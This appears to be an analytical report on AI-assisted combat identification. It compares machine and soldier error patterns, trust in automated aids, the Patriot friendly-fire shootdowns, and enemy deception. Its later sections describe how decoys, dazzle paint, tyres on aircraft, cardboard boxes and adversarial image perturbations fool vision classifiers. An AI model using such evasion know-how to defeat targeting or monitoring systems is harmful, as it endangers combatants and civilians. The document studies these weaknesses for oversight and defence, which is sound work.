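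The wording may be out of date. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The deadline fell in early September. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that an update with much weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

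CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets. The change would matter for combat identification because the 2023 directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. An unarmed drone that labels vehicles for someone else to attack could fall outside the directive.

Written requirements also have limited effect if programmes do not follow them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials said that AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. The surveyed projects included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

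The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes banning those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, where and for how long they operate, and their use near civilians. The paper leaves out tools that only advise a human decision-maker, so the rules would not cover many combat identification aids.

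Under the ICRC's reading of existing law, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. That requires predicting the conditions in which the weapon might strike unlawfully. A commander who knew that the weapon tended to mistake ambulances for troop carriers could keep it out of areas where ambulances operate, whether or not a person would have made the same mistake.

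Neither the directive nor the ICRC's proposed rules call for human-like errors or specify how predictable a machine must be. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studied this problem in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, says it was still unclear what "predictable" and "understandable" meant for an intelligent system, or how anyone could measure and enforce a threshold. One possible measure is the share of a machine's errors that its trained supervisors foresee, and the share of its correct labels that they doubt.

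No such score is likely to be perfect. According to a later report on data problems, summarised in UNIDIR (2021), autonomous systems will have some failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", because conditions in use differ from those in testing. If that is right, supervisors need both practice in predicting the errors that can be predicted and a way to limit the damage from the rest.

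### The mistakes soldiers make themselves

To judge whether a machine errs like a soldier, researchers need to know which vehicles soldiers confuse, at what distance and after what training. In most of the vision experiments, the human errors came from students and other members of the public looking at everyday objects.

In 1958, John Johnson of the US Army's engineering laboratories studied how much detail observers need to make out military targets. He compared people's ability to make out the targets with their ability to see patterns of dark and light bars through the same equipment. He expressed the result as the number of bar pairs observers would have to distinguish across the target's smallest dimension to succeed half the time. The last column below is calculated for a vehicle that observers detect half the time at 6 km, assuming that visible detail shrinks in proportion to distance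 and that the air is clear.

| Judgment | Bar pairs needed | Distance for 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Something is there | 1.0 | 6.0 km |
| Which way it is facing | 1.4 | 4.3 km |
| What kind of thing it is, such as a tank or a truck | 4.0 | 1.5 km |
| Which model it is | 6.4 | 0.9 km |

A crew may therefore detect a vehicle long before they can identify it. If it is within range of their gun, they can fire without knowing what it is. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews often fought at long range and in poor visibility.

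Johnson's figures help define "human-like" performance. A machine whose accuracy fell at the same distances as a soldier's would at least fail in conditions the soldier recognised as difficult. But the figures are averages over targets and observers, and do not show which tank people mistake for which other tank.

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds, which have short wings, and the pilots saw them only briefly while flying past at high speed. The jets' electronic interrogation had also failed to establish that the helicopters were friendly, partly because the helicopters were using the wrong code for that area.

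The second pilot did not independently confirm the lead pilot's identification. According to Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of the incident, he radioed "Tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds. A vision model that judged helicopters by their outline, as people tend to, might also have confirmed the mistake. One that relied on another feature might have contradicted it, but the pilots would then have had to believe the model over their own eyes.

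*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a similar failure on the ground. In August 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers.

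Those three sources were probably not independent. Tired soldiers who believe the enemy is approaching are more likely to interpret movement as hostile, so a false expectation can mislead everyone who shares it. If the sources had been independent, and each had been wrong one time in ten, all three would have been wrong together only one time in a thousand.

Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but argues against letting a machine decide whether to fire. A machine would be more likely to detect a contradiction if it did not share the platoon's expectations. A model that receives only the picture has no information that an enemy is supposed to be near, so its errors will differ from soldiers' errors in such cases, even if it recognises shapes exactly as they do.

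An armed force could test how closely a machine's identification errors resemble those of trained crews by showing both the same pictures, taken with the sensors they use in the field, at several distances and in several kinds of weather. It would record every label, including the wrong ones, and repeat the test after further training, since practice may change which vehicles people confuse. It would also have to give some crews misleading intelligence beforehand, or the test would miss the kind of error that Ramos describes.

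### Experiments with automated aids

Three experiments from the 2000s examined how people use aids for finding or identifying targets. The researchers controlled when the aids failed, so the results reflect how people react to errors and depend little on the technology of the time. None of the experiments tested soldiers in combat.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students at Cameron University slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base. The students had to say whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

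The explanation was essentially that the aid looked for human shapes and that other things, such as the shading from a tree, could resemble one. A person could easily make the same mistake, which may be why the students forgave it. They could also have used the explanation to spot slides on which the aid was likely to be wrong, but their undeserved trust rose, which suggests that this was not the main effect. An armed force that explains a machine's weaknesses to supervisors would need to check that they then catch more of its errors, not just that they are more willing to use it.

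Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) studied errors of the opposite kind in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, in which people searched for targets with an aid that made mistakes. In the first of two studies, the aid missed targets on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for another. In the second, it failed either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials. Its errors on easy trials were misses for some people and false alarms for others.

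In both studies, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones, which made their overall performance worse. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

Those lost corrections would matter a lot with Machine B, whose errors are all on vehicles in plain view. A supervisor working alone would misidentify 20 harder vehicles that Machine B labels correctly. If the machine's strange mistakes led the supervisor to reject its advice on half of those 20, ten errors that it could have corrected would remain.

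The third experiment, *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), came closest to a soldier's task. It simulated an aid that sends an electronic query to a target. A reply from a transponder shows that the target is friendly. Without a reply, the aid reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

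How much a soldier should infer from "unknown" depends on the mix of friends and enemies among the targets. Suppose one friendly transponder in ten fails and no enemy ever sends a friendly reply. The table shows what "unknown" would mean for two different mixes of 100 targets, excluding civilians.

| | 50 friends, 50 enemies | 90 friends, 10 enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Friends reported as "unknown" | 5 | 9 |
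| Enemies reported as "unknown" | 50 | 10 |
| Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy | 91% | 53% |

The device works equally well in both columns. The soldier should nevertheless demand much stronger visual evidence in the second. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, gives the point at which firing becomes the better choice. Suppose a glimpse of the target is L times as likely if the target is an enemy as it is if the target is a friend. The soldier should fire only if:

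L > (chance of friend / chance of enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy)

If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold is 1 with the first mix and 9 with the second. Evidence just strong enough to justify firing with the first mix would be far too weak with the second.

Wang and colleagues had 24 participants do the task with and without the aid, at different levels of reliability, and told half of them how reliable it was. They measured how readily participants decided to fire, called response bias, separately from how well they told targets apart. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately. Participants' trust in the aid's reports was related both to how reliable they believed it was and to how much they relied on it, but their belief about its reliability did not by itself predict reliance.

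Telling soldiers how reliable the machine is helps them judge how cautious to be with every "unknown", though it doesn't help them foresee any particular error. They can use this information even if the failures are random, as those caused by broken transponders may be. But a figure measured on a training range could mislead them in battle, because the mix of friends and enemies would probably be different.

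### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks objects by radar. Its software classifies each object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The board of inquiry's findings, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, describe a series of failures. As the Tornado descended, its track met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they were based on many missiles from around the world. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic query, probably because of a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked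 a wider picture of the air traffic because some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed that a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and noted that operators learned to trust the software. Patriot was designed to be so automatic because a ballistic missile attack leaves little time for discussion. The board recommended giving operators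 more oversight and control.

The crews could have foreseen such errors if someone had taught them when to expect them. The rule is fairly simple. A fast aircraft that descends towards a base and whose transponder does not answer resembles an incoming missile on the measurements the software used. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that earlier tests had revealed problems with misclassified tracks, but operator training had not dealt with them adequately.

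Crews were unlikely to learn about the software's errors from experience alone. If the software misclassified one friendly track in 10,000 and a crew watched 200 tracks a day, the crew would see such an error about once every 50 days, an interval longer than the main phase of the invasion. Participants in the civilian experiments on predicting a model, by contrast, saw dozens of labelled examples, including many errors by the model. Crews would have to first encounter rare errors in a simulator.

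It is harder to say whether a person would have made Patriot's mistakes, because the answer depends on what the person could see. Anyone who saw the Tornado clearly would have known that it was an aircraft. But the crew saw a symbol on a screen and measurements such as height and speed. A person given only those measurements and the same broad criteria might well have classified the Tornado as a missile too.

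Error consistency means little in this case, because the Patriot crew had no image to judge and the machine's classification was part of what they saw. A crew that accepted every classification would have a κ of 1 with the machine, even if they would have labelled the aircraft differently by eye. Making the software's errors more human-like would have done little to help the Patriot crew. A camera view, or contact with other units that knew where the Tornado was, could have given them grounds to dispute the classification.

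### When the information is already wrong

Some wrong strikes involve no mistake of perception. On 7 May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US officials said the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. Planners had miscalculated the agency's location, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not show the embassy at the address it had moved to several years earlier.

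A vision model could have matched the building to the one in the target file perfectly, and a supervisor looking at the same picture would have agreed. Both would have counted as correct in a test of image recognition, so no value of κ could have revealed the danger. The useful check in such a case is to find out from the file who last confirmed what the building is used for, and when.

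## What changes when an enemy is trying to cause the mistakes?

An enemy can influence what a machine and its supervisor see, so error consistency (κ) measured in a laboratory may not hold in war. A machine with more human-like errors would resist some tricks, such as odd paint that confuses only machines, but would still be vulnerable to decoys and camouflage designed to fool people. Its supervisor would probably fall for those too.

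### An enemy changes the mix of pictures

Most tests of error consistency use everyday objects, brief views and distortions such as noise or blur that aren't designed to exploit a particular observer's weaknesses. Participants also know that every picture shows something on a short list. The resulting κ is measured on one collection of images, and an enemy can change how often each kind of image appears.

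In the opening example, each machine misidentifies 20 of 100 vehicles, and only Machine A makes the same errors as the supervisor. Suppose Machine B's errors all involve an unfamiliar paint scheme. An enemy facing Machine A hides another 40 vehicles under netting, and an enemy facing Machine B paints all 100 in that scheme. The table shows the result if both tricks always work.

| | Machine's errors | Supervisor's errors when working alone | Shared errors |
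|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A, in tests | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Machine A, 40 more vehicles hidden | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine B, in tests | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Machine B, all vehicles repainted | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Machine A's κ with its supervisor stays at 1, although the errors that nobody catches have tripled. Machine B has become useless, but a supervisor who looks at the pictures would soon notice, because 80 easily recognisable vehicles have the wrong label.

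Human-like errors are also easier for the enemy to predict. If a supervisor can guess where a machine will fail by asking what they would find hard themselves, an enemy can too, and it could test camouflage on its own soldiers without ever seeing the machine. To exploit Machine B, the enemy would need access to it or a lot of trial and error.

Keeping the machine secret protects it only partly, because different networks often share weaknesses. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to mislead one group of networks and then tested them on two others. The alterations misled those two 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the kind of picture.

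Thermal, radar and overhead images may produce other patterns of error. For example, Russian decoy drones stuffed with foam or rags look the same on radar as armed ones, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*.

### Decoys that fool people too

In 2022, Ukraine built wooden decoys of HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, which summarises a Washington Post report, describes them as potentially indistinguishable from real launchers through a Russian drone's camera. A senior Ukrainian official said they had drawn at least ten cruise missiles in a few weeks. The official was anonymous and had an interest in making the decoys sound effective, but Russia has published similar evidence. One Russian video shows a drone homing in on what appears to be a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher. According to Forces News' *From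 bouncy castles to the battlefield*, the launcher was a decoy designed by Victor Talanov.

A person looking through the drone's camera could easily have made these mistakes, and probably did. A machine that recognised launchers the way people do would have confirmed the error. One that relied on fine surface detail might have flagged the wood, if the camera was sharp enough to show it.

Decoy makers are also trying to fool the additional sensors that could help catch these mistakes. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports that a Chinese manufacturer advertises inflatable equipment that imitates the heat and radio signals of real weapons, but it gives no test results to support the claim. Even a decoy that fools no one can be useful, because the other side has to spend time checking targets before it uses scarce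 weapons. A supervisor who knows decoys are around will also doubt more of the machine's correct labels.

Decoys can also spoil the feedback supervisors learn from. In the same Washington Post report, reprinted in the Press Herald, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, said that Russian forces might be overstating their successes after hitting HIMARS decoys. If a machine labels a decoy as a launcher, and a supervisor accepts the label, watches the explosion and records a destroyed launcher, they will count the label as correct. After ten such strikes they would trust the machine more, even though it was wrong every time.

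An enemy can also deceive the person without deceiving the machine. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes making a fake radio call from a Ukrainian command post in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might have captured. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, apparently with a prisoner. A vision model given only images would not have reacted to the call. Maurin, whose company develops decoys, argues that deception should now also target software that classifies what sensors detect, but calls the effect on such software a proposal, "not an observed result".

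### Tricks that fool only the machine

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how US Marines evaded a detector that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed to recognise people. According to WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), which retells the story, the developers spent a week training the detector on Marines and then put it in an exposed place for the Marines to approach. Two somersaulted towards it for about 300 yards, and two others crept up under a cardboard box, giggling. The detector detected none of them. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that others got past by hiding behind a tree.

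HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* shows that the story is an anecdote, which the book attributes to someone called "Phil". The story includes no error rate, and the detector is now several years old.

The somersaults would not have fooled a person. They resemble the objects in unusual poses that older networks misidentified and people recognised when they had time to look. The box is less clear-cut. In a single photograph, a person would see only a box and label it as one, just as a machine would. A person at the scene would become suspicious because the box was moving and giggling, and because boxes don't normally approach sentries. Tests of error consistency usually show one still image at a time, so they cannot measure the advantage a person gets from movement, sound and that knowledge.

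In 2026, Russia began painting some of its supply trucks with bold white stripes or leaf-like swirls. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, thinks the aim is to confuse Ukrainian drones that recognise vehicles automatically. A person would still recognise a painted truck and would spot it much more easily, so Newdick expects the paint to be useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) reports that people were still flying battlefield drones remotely in July 2026, so the paint may matter mainly against drones that search for trucks by themselves far behind the front.

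It is unclear whether the stripes work. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says they push trucks "out of distribution" for a classifier trained on ordinary trucks, according to Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that a Russian blogger doubted they would affect modern drones at all, and that Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, said paint would offer little protection against thermal sensors.

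The evidence is slightly better for the tyres that Russia has laid on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, as Newdick reports. Moore gave no figures. A person looking at the same picture would probably still recognise the plane.

The stripes and the box are both meant to make a machine overlook something, which is worse for the supervisor than a wrong label. A supervisor who reviews only the targets that a machine reports will never see the picture of the truck it missed, no matter how good their eyesight is or how rarely they share the machine's errors. To catch such failures, someone has to look at pictures in which the machine found nothing, for example a random sample of them.

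Stripes can mislead people too, but about other things. The British navy introduced "dazzle" paint in 1917 to make it harder to judge a ship's course and speed through a submarine's periscope.

### Altered images that affect both

Researchers can also mislead a network with small, calculated changes to an image, known as adversarial perturbations. People see the changes as faint noise, if at all, but a network may change its label from "panda" to "gibbon". Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such changes also affect people.

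Researchers altered photographs from three pairs of categories so that neural networks would mistake one category in each pair for the other. The changes were visible, shifting brightness by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and chose between the two categories. For comparison, they also saw unaltered photographs and photographs with the same changes added upside down. The upside-down changes were just as strong but hardly affected the networks.

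| Categories | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered photographs | Less accurate than with upside-down changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

About two thirds of people did worse than with the upside-down version, compared with the roughly half expected if the direction of the changes made no difference to them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to analyse the same data, and reports an average rise in errors of four to nine percentage points.

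The changes also influenced which wrong answer people gave. On some trials, neither answer was right. For example, participants might see an aeroplane with changes that made networks more likely to call it a dog, and have to choose "cat" or "dog". For all three pairs of categories, they chose the one favoured by the changes on more than half of these trials.

Elsayed and colleagues report that the altered pictures generally did not fool people who had time to study them. In a later test of cats and dogs by Veerabadran and colleagues, 50 people with no time limit made errors on 13.5% of altered pictures and 8.9% of the upside-down controls. The researchers acknowledge that the changes may have covered useful details, which would make the pictures harder to identify without steering people towards a particular answer.

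Three further experiments, with nearly 400 people each, tested much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels. Participants looked at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose, for example, the more cat-like one, even if the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. On average, about 54% to 56% of people's choices matched the version that networks would favour, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In one of the experiments, the two versions were altered towards different wrong categories. With the smallest changes, people chose the version altered towards the category they were asked about on 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to design the changes did so on 85.3%.

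The effect on people is therefore real but very small. It appeared when people had to compare two nearly identical pictures, which a supervisor would rarely do. When people labelled one altered picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels. These changes were much subtler than those in the pictures that Zhou and Firestone disagreed about with Dujmović and colleagues. A supervisor who looked at an altered picture of a truck would almost always still see a truck and could correct the machine, but one who saw only a symbol on a map, as the Patriot crews did, would have no way to tell that the label was wrong.

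The overlap might grow if machine vision were more like human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues showed 396 people pairs of pictures altered to mislead either a convolutional network or a model built on the same principle as vision transformers. The two models were about equally accurate, but the second relied slightly more on shape (a shape bias of 47%, against 42%). People tended to find the pictures altered to mislead the second model more like the intended wrong category, perhaps because the changes followed the edges of objects more closely.

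This evidence is thin because it comes from only two models, but it suggests that to fool a more human-like machine, an enemy would have to make changes that mean more to people. The supervisor might then be more likely to notice something odd about a vehicle, or more likely to be fooled along with the machine, which could depend on how long they had to look.

All these experiments altered image files. An enemy would usually have to alter a real vehicle, which is harder because a vehicle looks different from every angle and distance. However, Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered images still misled networks when photographed under varying conditions.

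### After someone discovers the trick

Tricks aimed at a machine may not last long. Humphreys expects any paint scheme to work only until developers retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of it. Newdick suggests that drones could learn to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Russia could respond with a new pattern, and how well developers could keep up is unclear.

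Retraining can also create new errors. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a similar logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. A person would be unlikely to mistake a delivery van for a military truck because of its logo, so a supervisor would have no reason to expect that mistake unless told what the latest update had trained the system to detect.
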